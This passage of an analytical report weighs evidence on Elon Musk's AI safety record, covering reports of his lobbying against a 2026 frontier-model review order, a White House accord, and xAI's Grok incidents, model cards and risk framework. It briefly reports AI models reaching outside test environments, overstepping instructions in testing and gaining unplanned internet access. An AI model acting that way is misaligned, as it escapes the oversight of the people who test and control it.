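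The hardest explanation to rule out is that Musk gave advice privately and it failed. His disputes with the White House tended to become public quickly. He posted about Stargate himself, and the press had the story of the Emirati deal within weeks. Several safety advocates were also hoping to hear that he had spoken up, and would have had every reason to repeat it. Still, reporters could easily have missed a quiet conversation with Sacks about model testing, because it makes a weaker story than a fight with Altman.

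Musk may also simply have liked the appointments, in which case he had no reason to lobby against them. He publicly welcomed both Sacks and Krishnan.

Messages between Musk and the transition team would best distinguish these explanations. If he proposed a candidate who took catastrophic risk seriously, or objected to one who didn't, then he cared about the risk but didn't get his way. If he recommended Sacks and Krishnan without mentioning safety, the case for indifference or approval becomes much stronger. Emails about the NIST firings could show whether he knew the AI Safety Institute was on the list and whether he tried to protect it. Sworn testimony from Sacks or Krishnan would also help, although both have an interest in how the story is told. White House records begin to open to public requests only five years after a president leaves office, which for this term means 2034.

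## Reports of private lobbying: the May 2026 executive order and the September accord

On 21 May 2026, three days after Musk lost his case against OpenAI, Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have let the government examine the most capable AI models before their release. Several news outlets reported that Musk had helped talk him out of signing it, which Musk denies. If the reports are true, this is the clearest known case of Musk privately opposing an AI safety measure.

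### What the draft order would have done

The order was a response to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, because hackers could have used it against banks, hospitals and governments. Soon after, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

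Most of the draft concerned the government's own defenses. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked copy. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have issued binding directives to secure civilian networks, and the government's personnel office would have expanded the hiring of security experts. The Treasury would have run a clearinghouse where officials and companies could find and patch flaws together.

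The fight was over Section 3, which dealt with frontier models. A developer could ask the government whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model", under a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) would set through classified tests. The developer could then choose whether to give officials and certain "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before release, so that they could find weaknesses before anyone exploited them. The drafters expected people to call this a disguised licensing scheme, so they added a clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

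Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took the objections seriously. A company that took part would ship its model later than one that didn't, officials could favor some firms when choosing the trusted partners, and a later government could use a voluntary program as the template for a compulsory one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, which might have been more than the government's testers could handle.

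OpenAI and Anthropic both indicated that they favored the reviews, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Inside the administration, a faction that reportedly included Bessent wanted Trump to sign. A week earlier, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had gone further and suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Steve Bannon and dozens of other Trump loyalists had just asked for mandatory tests.

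Musk had less commercial reason to oppose the order than one might expect. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed in early May to let CAISI examine its models before release. Under the new program, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held their models back for up to three months, while xAI, which was trying to catch up with them, could have declined to join. The order would have threatened xAI mainly if the voluntary reviews became compulsory.

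### 20 and 21 May

By the start of the week, the order looked settled. Michael Kratsios and two other senior officials had briefed David Sacks, who had stepped down as AI czar in March but still advised Trump. Sacks signaled he could accept the draft, according to a Washington Post account relayed in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. On Tuesday the 19th, industry officials received a summary. Some wanted to cut the 90 days to 14 and put the intelligence agencies in charge of the reviews.

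On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office ceremony the following afternoon. This list comes from Frazier and Rozenshtein and does not include xAI. Late that night Sacks began to raise concerns that the reviews might one day become mandatory and that a future administration might abuse them.

On Thursday morning Sacks called Trump and told him that companies were already cooperating, and that government reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks made the call "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it" (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

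The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that morning that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also talked to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places their conversations, like Sacks's, between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The press accounts give no exact time for either conversation or for Trump's decision. The dispute about Musk depends on whether he talked to Trump before or after that decision.

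### The competing accounts

The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had convinced Trump not to sign the executive order. Musk responded on X: "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order." He added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Semafor also named all three men, citing people familiar with the matter.

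| Account | Who or what stopped the order | Musk's part |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, relayed by The Decoder | Calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Warned Trump that the reviews could slow AI development |
| Semafor | Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and others in the industry | Helped persuade the White House by appealing to accelerationists on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff |
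| Axios | Mainly Trump's own dislike of regulation, which Sacks shared | Spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning |
| Politico (Cai and colleagues) | Sacks, with some other industry leaders also opposed | Not named |
| Musk, quoted by Pigman | No explanation | Did not know the contents and spoke with Trump only after the decision |
| Meta, quoted by Pigman | No explanation | Not mentioned; Zuckerberg spoke with Trump only after the decision |

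All four newsrooms report that Sacks opposed the order, and three of them name Musk. Musk agrees that he and Trump talked at about that time, but he disputes that they talked before Trump decided and that he knew enough about the order to argue against it.

Axios' account is compatible with Musk's denial. Trump canceled the ceremony on Thursday morning, so he could have made his decision, told his staff and then spoken with Musk before noon, which would fit Axios' timing. The Post's version cannot be reconciled with Musk's in this way, because Musk could not have persuaded Trump to drop the order if Trump had already dropped it before they spoke.

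Semafor's version is harder to compare with Musk's denial, because he denied speaking to the president before the decision, while Semafor's sources described an effort that succeeded partly by reaching sympathetic lower-level officials. Part of this fits later reporting that Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, joined Sacks in pushing for language against licensing in the June order. That reporting confirms that opponents of the order had allies in the White House, but it doesn't show that Musk sought their help.

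Several other outlets repeated the claim about Musk, but not all of their reports are independent evidence for it. Kahn and The Decoder relied on earlier reports. Semafor and the Post had their own sources, but these may have overlapped. The sources may also have inferred Musk's influence from his contact with Trump. An official who learned that Trump had talked to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg within a few hours, and then saw him cancel the ceremony, could easily conclude that all three had talked him into it.

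Such reports are also weakest on timing. Cai and colleagues write in one passage that Sacks objected to Trump "in the days before" the planned release, and in another that he began raising concerns only on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday. All four newsrooms report Sacks's role, and if the accounts are this unclear about him, they can't be relied on to show whether Musk's conversation came before or after a decision Trump made the same morning.

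Musk had good reasons to deny the story. He had just told a jury that OpenAI had betrayed its mission of developing AI safely, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. He was not under oath when he made the denial. However, his denial was specific, and Trump or anyone with access to the White House phone logs could have contradicted it. Meta's matching account of Zuckerberg's conversation also supports him a little, though Meta had much the same interest in denying the story.

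Musk's claim that he still did not know what was in the order is the least convincing part of his denial. The White House had briefed technology executives on it, and Axios had published details that week. Musk may well not have read the draft, but it is hard to believe he had no idea what it was about.

If Musk did object, he may have made no difference. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and described the order as something only doomers wanted. Four people told Politico that scheduling also played a part, because several chief executives could not come at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send less senior people. Besides Sacks's call, Trump therefore had at least two reasons unrelated to Musk for postponing the event.

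There is strong evidence for Sacks's role but not for Musk's. Reports from two newsrooms with their own sources deserve somewhat more weight than a post by an interested party, so Musk probably said something against the order before Trump dropped it. But the difference in weight is small, and a conclusion about Musk's beliefs shouldn't depend on it.

The most useful evidence would be White House call logs and a record of when Trump's staff learned that the ceremony was off. Together they would show whether Musk's call came first, but not what he said, so someone who heard the conversation would also have to testify. Congress could ask for this evidence long before the public can, although the White House would probably resist releasing the call logs.

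### What remains if Musk's denial is true

If Musk is telling the truth, he did not help kill the order, and there is little evidence that he has ever privately lobbied against AI safety rules. His best-documented intervention, over the Emirati data center in 2025, was about getting xAI a share of the project.

That would still leave Musk's failure to act. The order was the administration's most formal attempt yet to set up reviews of frontier models, and Musk said he did not know what was in it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both learned enough about it to support it. Musk spoke with the president shortly after the cancellation. He may have argued for the order then, but he did not say so in his post, and none of these reports suggests it. This resembles his silence in 2025 about SB 53 and the proposal to block state AI laws.

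Not supporting an order is weaker evidence than lobbying against it. This order dealt mainly with hackers and critical infrastructure, so someone worried about superintelligence might have considered it irrelevant. But it would have given officials early access to the most powerful models, which is roughly what the federal "referee" Musk called for in 2023 would have needed.

In July, Musk said that rival labs should review each other's models and that the government should step in only as a last resort. Someone with that opinion could easily have disliked the May order, but this does not show that Musk called the president about it, since plenty of people disliked the order and most of them made no such call.

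### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after he canceled the first signing, this time without a ceremony. The government now had up to 30 days to review a model instead of 90, and participation was still voluntary. In a post about the order, the White House stressed that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

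Sacks had again been central to the negotiations. A source told Axios that he secured the 30-day window and kept the reviews voluntary while others pushed to make them mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). He and Baasch also wanted a ban on licensing. However, the sentence on licensing that Axios quotes from the signed order is identical to the one Frazier and Rozenshtein quote from the May draft, so the draft already contained this protection when Sacks told Trump that he feared a licensing regime.

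Apart from the shorter window, it is hard to identify a major change. O'Brien reported on the day of the signing that it was not immediately clear how far the two versions differed. Sacks had called the president to stop the first version but publicly praised the second, saying that it "expressly forbids" new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). If Musk did help stop the May order, the main lasting effect was to shorten a voluntary review by 60 days. That is a real loss for anyone who wants careful testing, but a much smaller one than the headlines in May implied.

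Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the new order an important step. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considered it a step in the right direction, but worried that the NSA's director would have too much discretion over which models to examine. He thought the director could use that discretion against companies the government was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Other critics feared that the order would reassure people while changing little about how companies release models, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). According to the article's headline, DOGE gutted the security teams that the plan depends on, which would make Musk partly responsible for any weakness in the testing. However, the March 2025 cuts at NIST had spared the technical staff.

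There is no public record of what Musk thought of the order. Axios' account of the final negotiations doesn't mention him, and O'Brien's survey of reactions includes nothing from him or xAI. The text was public by then, so Musk could no longer plausibly say he didn't know what was in it. His three largest American competitors welcomed the order, and he could have done the same without losing anything.

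### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after posting "Dario is right", Musk attended a White House lunch about AI. He was one of 31 guests, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence there. The name reflected an order Trump signed the same day, which required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

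The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

- Controls within the company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
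- An internal team to confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, which resembles the regular calls between labs that Musk had proposed in July.

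The June order was mostly about people using AI to attack computer systems. The accord also deals with models that do so without anyone intending it, and in that respect it is closer to Musk's warnings. This problem had become urgent because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models reached outside their test environments.

But the accord is much weaker than what Amodei had asked for in the essay Musk endorsed. According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026), it sets no penalties and no timeline. None of its four layers limits how fast companies develop AI, so a company could hire an auditor, appoint a board committee and still train its next model as fast as before. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

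Musk signed for xAI himself. The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, whom Musk had sued, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, so Musk presumably signed by choice. His signature gives critics a standard to hold xAI to. It is unclear how much the board committee would restrain him, because xAI is part of SpaceX and the committee would probably consist of directors of a company he runs.

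The people reported to have shaped the text were Zuckerberg, Huang and administration officials. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before the lunch. Huang helped gather support for it.

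The evidence for Zuckerberg's role in September is much stronger than that for Musk's role in May. Gold had one source, and two others confirmed the account. Politico then confirmed it independently with five people familiar with the meeting. Meta declined to comment to Politico, whereas it had disputed the Post's story in May. Zuckerberg also told reporters he had wanted the accord to be "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. The claim about Musk in May met a flat denial, and reporters never established the timing.

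After the lunch, Trump and several of the executives spoke to reporters outside the West Wing. Musk spoke for 94 seconds of the roughly 32-minute session, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). He praised "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me", correcting himself to use Trump's new term, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. He said the most likely result was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income, in which robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he himself could get. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out. Musk replied that jobs had always changed.

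Musk's optimism was not new and is compatible with his estimate of the risk, but less than three weeks earlier he had publicly agreed that companies should slow down. He now stood beside the president, who had rejected that idea, and Stanciuc quotes Musk only on the benefits. Amodei, who spoke for 36 seconds, stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported. Zuckerberg had used the same phrase about his own draft, so Musk could have said at least that much without offending anyone there.

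## How xAI has behaved as an AI developer

Musk has far more control over xAI than he ever had over policy in Washington, so the company's record is the best guide to what he does when few people can overrule him.

### Founding and growth

Nevada's business records date xAI's incorporation to 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter.

Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public good as well as profit. CNBC later found in Nevada records that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose. Outsiders can rarely enforce a benefit corporation's duties, so giving up the status freed xAI from few practical constraints, though keeping it would also have been easy.

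xAI grew fast. In 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus, a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips. By its own account, this took 122 days, and doubling the number of chips took another 92. To get electricity quickly, xAI ran gas turbines on the site before the county had issued a permit for them. A second data center, Colossus II, followed. In April 2026, Musk said that xAI was training seven models there at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

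xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares that June in the biggest initial public offering on record, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Musk had testified only weeks earlier that the profit motive creates some safety risk at xAI. The listing added public shareholders who expect a return.

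### Grok's public failures

In July 2025 Grok, which answers users' questions on X, began praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company apologized for "the horrific behavior many experienced". Musk launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after these posts.

*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes two related problems that soon appeared in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found a meme about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and sided with them. xAI said it had fixed both problems by changing Grok's instructions. The second problem is awkward for Musk's theory that a truth-seeking AI will be safe, because his own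 model was deferring to its owner's views instead of seeking the truth.

A worse scandal began around the end of December 2025, when users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk blamed users for "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, according to Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk*. That explanation is weak, since many of the requests were simple enough that any tester could have tried them before release.

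People who worry about extinction disagree about whether such episodes count as safety evidence. The episodes bear on Musk's proposed solution, because he hopes to make a superintelligence safe by giving it the right values, and in 2025 his company could not predict how a much weaker model would answer a question about its surname. But an offensive chatbot can't destroy humanity, and a model's danger depends mainly on its capabilities. Someone could therefore consider Grok's offensive answers irrelevant to Musk's fears and blame him only for building frontier models.

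Several people responsible for safety left xAI around this time. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that backs AI safety research, among other things. CNN reported in January 2026 that three employees who had worked on safety had announced their exits in the weeks before the image scandal. None of them publicly gave a reason, and people were leaving every part of xAI, so the departures don't prove that Musk drove out the safety staff. But a former employee, speaking anonymously, told The Verge in February that safety was a dead organization at the company.

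### Safety reports

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also criticized the company. Both worked for competitors, and Google and OpenAI had recently released models before their reports were ready. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but Nolan notes that he gave no results.

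xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) (xAI's term for a system card) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The company was quicker that autumn and dated xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November, the day of release. Then it slipped again. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026 with no card, which Forkast contrasted with OpenAI's detailed account of how GPT-5.6 had overstepped its instructions in testing. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed six days later.

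By then the delay may have broken the law as well as custom. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. xAI appears to have missed that deadline, unless it had published the required information in some other form. The card for its next model, Grok 4.6, is dated 12 August 2026, the day of the launch. xAI corrected several of the card's safety results five days later.

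### The risk framework

In a risk framework, a developer states in advance which dangers it tests for and what results would stop a release. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version, and released one in August. The version of 30 December 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control and sets one numerical limit for each (xAI, 2025).

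The strongest part of the framework is its limit for malicious use, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI worked with experts from SecureBio, NIST and RAND to identify the steps at which someone making a biological or chemical weapon would need help, such as getting around controls on supplies, and it uses filters to block conversations about those steps.

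For loss of control, xAI's limit is a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A stricter limit would still cover only a small part of the danger, because an AI that tried to escape its developers' control would also need to be good at hacking. xAI acknowledges this and says it tracks hacking ability as part of malicious use, but it set no limit on that ability. It relied on training its models to refuse harmful requests, because outside testers had found them less skilled at cyberattacks than a human professional.

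The framework's tone is also surprising for a company run by Musk, who has put the chance of annihilation at 20%. In it, xAI calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". xAI also promises enough security to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. That standard doesn't cover theft by the Chinese government, though Musk considers China the main competitor.

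Other passages commit xAI to little. The company "may" publish reviews of whether it is following the framework, or estimates of how much of its code AI writes. Employees can report violations anonymously and are protected from retaliation. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded xAI, found that nobody has clear authority to act on a breach and called the limits "effectively non-binding".

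### What the Grok 4.6 card contains

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives results for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, child safety, self-harm and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. Under a standard set of such tricks, Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of forbidden requests, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. The card also discloses that compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on another set. xAI says outside evaluators tested a version without safeguards and confirmed its findings on cyber capabilities, but it does not name the evaluators.

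Some of the results are hard to check against the framework. xAI reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, well below the limit of 50%, but it measured this with a modified version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying. It also states that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. The December 2025 framework has no threshold for knowledge, only for how often a model answers restricted questions, although xAI may have added a knowledge threshold since. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology on which expert virologists averaged about 22% in their own specialties, and it is unclear what score would have been too high.

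xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, had a section on loss of control. Four months later, the Grok 4.6 card had no section by that name, only one on "behaviors" with tests of honesty and flattery. It did have a new section on how well the model could help build its successors. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven changes to the code, three of which xAI now uses. The gains were small, at 1.5% and 3.1% for the two stages of producing an answer.

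A month later, Amodei gave AI's growing role in its own development as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Musk agreed with the essay, but his company had presented the same trend as a selling point. xAI expects further gains from models that improve their own training, and neither the card nor the December framework limits this ability.

xAI has done better in outside testing than its reputation would suggest. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested whether models refuse disguised requests for dangerous biological work while still helping with routine research. The updated Grok 4.6 did best of all the models LatchBio had tried, and much better than earlier versions, so xAI seems to have improved its safeguards after the initial release. SpaceXAI publicized the result in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). This is good evidence that xAI can do competent safety work on a defined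 problem, at least on the kind of catastrophe for which it had a clear limit.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in July 2026. The expert panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators. These are the grades of the five American ones, with their scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
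|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F | D | F |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, ahead of only DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. The reviewers cited the sexualized images, "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, and a lack of evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

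There are reasons to be cautious about xAI's F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates of action against catastrophic risk. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, while the four American companies ranked above it all did, so it may have lost points for practices it never described. The institute also added two indicators, safety incidents and military use, to the current harms category, which may account for part of xAI's fall. A grudge against Musk is an unlikely reason for the grade, since he was an early supporter of the institute, according to The American Bazaar.

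The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards and the LatchBio tests, so xAI would probably do somewhat better on risk assessment today. xAI and Meta both received an F for existential safety. xAI's grade is harder to excuse because Musk, unlike Meta's chief executive, has spent twelve years warning about extinction.

### The Pentagon and CAISI

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost its contract. According to Axios, xAI and OpenAI both moved to replace it, and xAI signed an agreement that lets the military use Grok. xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI committed to deploying its systems in the military "without ideological constraints".

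In 2018 Musk signed a pledge, organized by the same institute, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that the military has put Grok into such a weapon. But Anthropic had asked for a restriction that would have kept its model out of these weapons, and Musk's company agreed to terms without one. Musk might answer that an elected government should decide how to use its weapons, which is a respectable position but differs from the pledge he signed.

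xAI has also opened itself to some government testing through its May 2026 agreement with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, so xAI was 21 months behind them. It is not clear what CAISI has tested since. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI thanks 14 organizations for evaluating the model. Most of them measured how well it codes or does office work, and CAISI is not on the list, although it could be one of the unnamed cyber evaluators.

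xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, although it cites the forum's best practices as a reference in its risk framework.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It argued that the law would violate the Fifth Amendment by destroying its trade secrets without compensation, would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and was too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

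xAI already publishes something similar in Europe. For the launch of Grok 4.6 there, SpaceXAI (2026) released a summary of its training content that lists scientific texts, legal documents, source code and posts on X, along with the approximate quantity of text. European law requires such a summary, and California may want different details. Still, xAI evidently managed to describe its training data in general terms without giving away the business.

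In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado, over a law that requires developers to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI again relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that the law would force it to build the state's views about fairness into Grok. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, four months after Trump ordered the department to challenge state AI laws.

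Neither law is about catastrophic risk, so someone could oppose both and still sincerely support SB 1047. xAI updated its risk framework to comply with SB 53 the day after it sued California, which suggests that it does not fight every rule. But the lawsuits show that xAI will spend money and effort on AI policy when it objects to a law. It has made no comparable effort for any safety law, including SB 1047, which Musk endorsed.

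### Computing power for Anthropic

Musk's companies also supply computing power to Anthropic, one of their strongest competitors. 凤凰网 reports, citing SpaceX's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, that Colossus II is training Grok 5 while also serving Anthropic under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

This gives Musk considerable leverage. In July 2026 a user of X said Musk could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. Musk answered that he would never cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly, "even as a competitor". He called Anthropic the current leader in AI and admitted he had been wrong to write it off a year earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

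Leasing 325,000 chips to Anthropic counts against the theory that Musk cares only about beating other labs, because Anthropic is the leader and needs the chips to stay ahead. The arrangement may also help safety a little if it gives more of the frontier to the company with the highest grade in the index. But renting out data centers is profitable, especially for a company whose own models attract fewer customers. The chips also let Anthropic train larger models sooner, so someone trying to slow down AI development would not ordinarily lease them.

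### After "Dario is right"

Musk endorsed slower AI development on 12 September 2026. This endorsement is the clearest test of xAI's behavior because he could have slowed development there without anyone's permission. In late August, he was still arguing that xAI needed to build powerful AI before others did, for a reason that Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of.

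Two days after the endorsement, Musk promoted his next models on X. He said Grok 4.8 would finish training that week, Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, and Grok 5 might achieve artificial general intelligence. This comes from DoNews' *马斯克称Grok 4.7对标Anthropic Opus 5.0，Grok 5或达AGI* (2026), a Chinese news brief written by an AI model, so the details may be unreliable.

On 21 September xAI released Grok 4.7, its most capable model to date. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it had a new base model and that engineers had given it harder training tasks and let it work on them for longer than its predecessor. The company had released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, so the gaps between releases were 35 and 40 days, and Musk's endorsement made no visible difference to the pace.

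xAI launched Grok 4.7 nine days after Amodei published his essay, so it must have done nearly all the work on the model beforehand. The model came with new safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models. xAI's actions over the following months are therefore more revealing than the launch.

xAI's next model was late, but not because anyone had chosen to slow down. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay partly to rewriting the company's training software, which was meant to improve later models. In early December, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in testing, and Grok 5, which he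 had planned for the first quarter of 2026, had not been released.

On the same day in November, a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to 凤凰网, he said no and called the Anthropic model a masterpiece, but said Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months. He was telling customers and shareholders how soon he would catch up, two months after agreeing that the industry should improve its models more slowly.

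The two are consistent if Musk thinks the leading companies should slow down while xAI, which is behind them, catches up. By the summer, though, xAI was not far behind. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an index that combines nine benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As xAI gets closer to the front, its progress puts more pressure on the other companies to go faster.

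Anthropic and OpenAI did more than xAI, which has announced no pause in training. Anthropic had embedded evaluators at work by November, and at the end of that month Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, not in response to Amodei's essay. These steps are modest, and both companies are still in the AI race.

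xAI has not announced any embedded evaluators either, though both rivals had promised them. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, but that is a poor excuse here, because xAI could have let a few outsiders watch its work without slowing its training of Grok 5.

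## Explanations for the gap between Musk's warnings and his conduct

Musk says AI may kill everyone, yet he builds it as fast as he can, and he did little to restrain it when he had access to the president. Musk and outside observers have offered five explanations: he thinks nobody can stop AI, he wants to hold back competitors, he cares more about other things, he distrusts officials, or he has changed his mind. Any of these is easy to fit to his conduct in hindsight, so it helps to ask what we would have expected beforehand if each were true.

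### Inevitability

In August 2026 Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools and which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore, who relays the remark, objects that if nobody will be able to control AI, it can't matter who builds it first.

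This is a fair objection to what Musk reportedly said, but he has a better version of the argument. He told Dwarkesh Patel that people can at least try to give AI the right values before it outgrows them. On that view, whoever builds it first would choose those values. This version depends on whether Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI would work and whether he would choose better values than Amodei or Hassabis.

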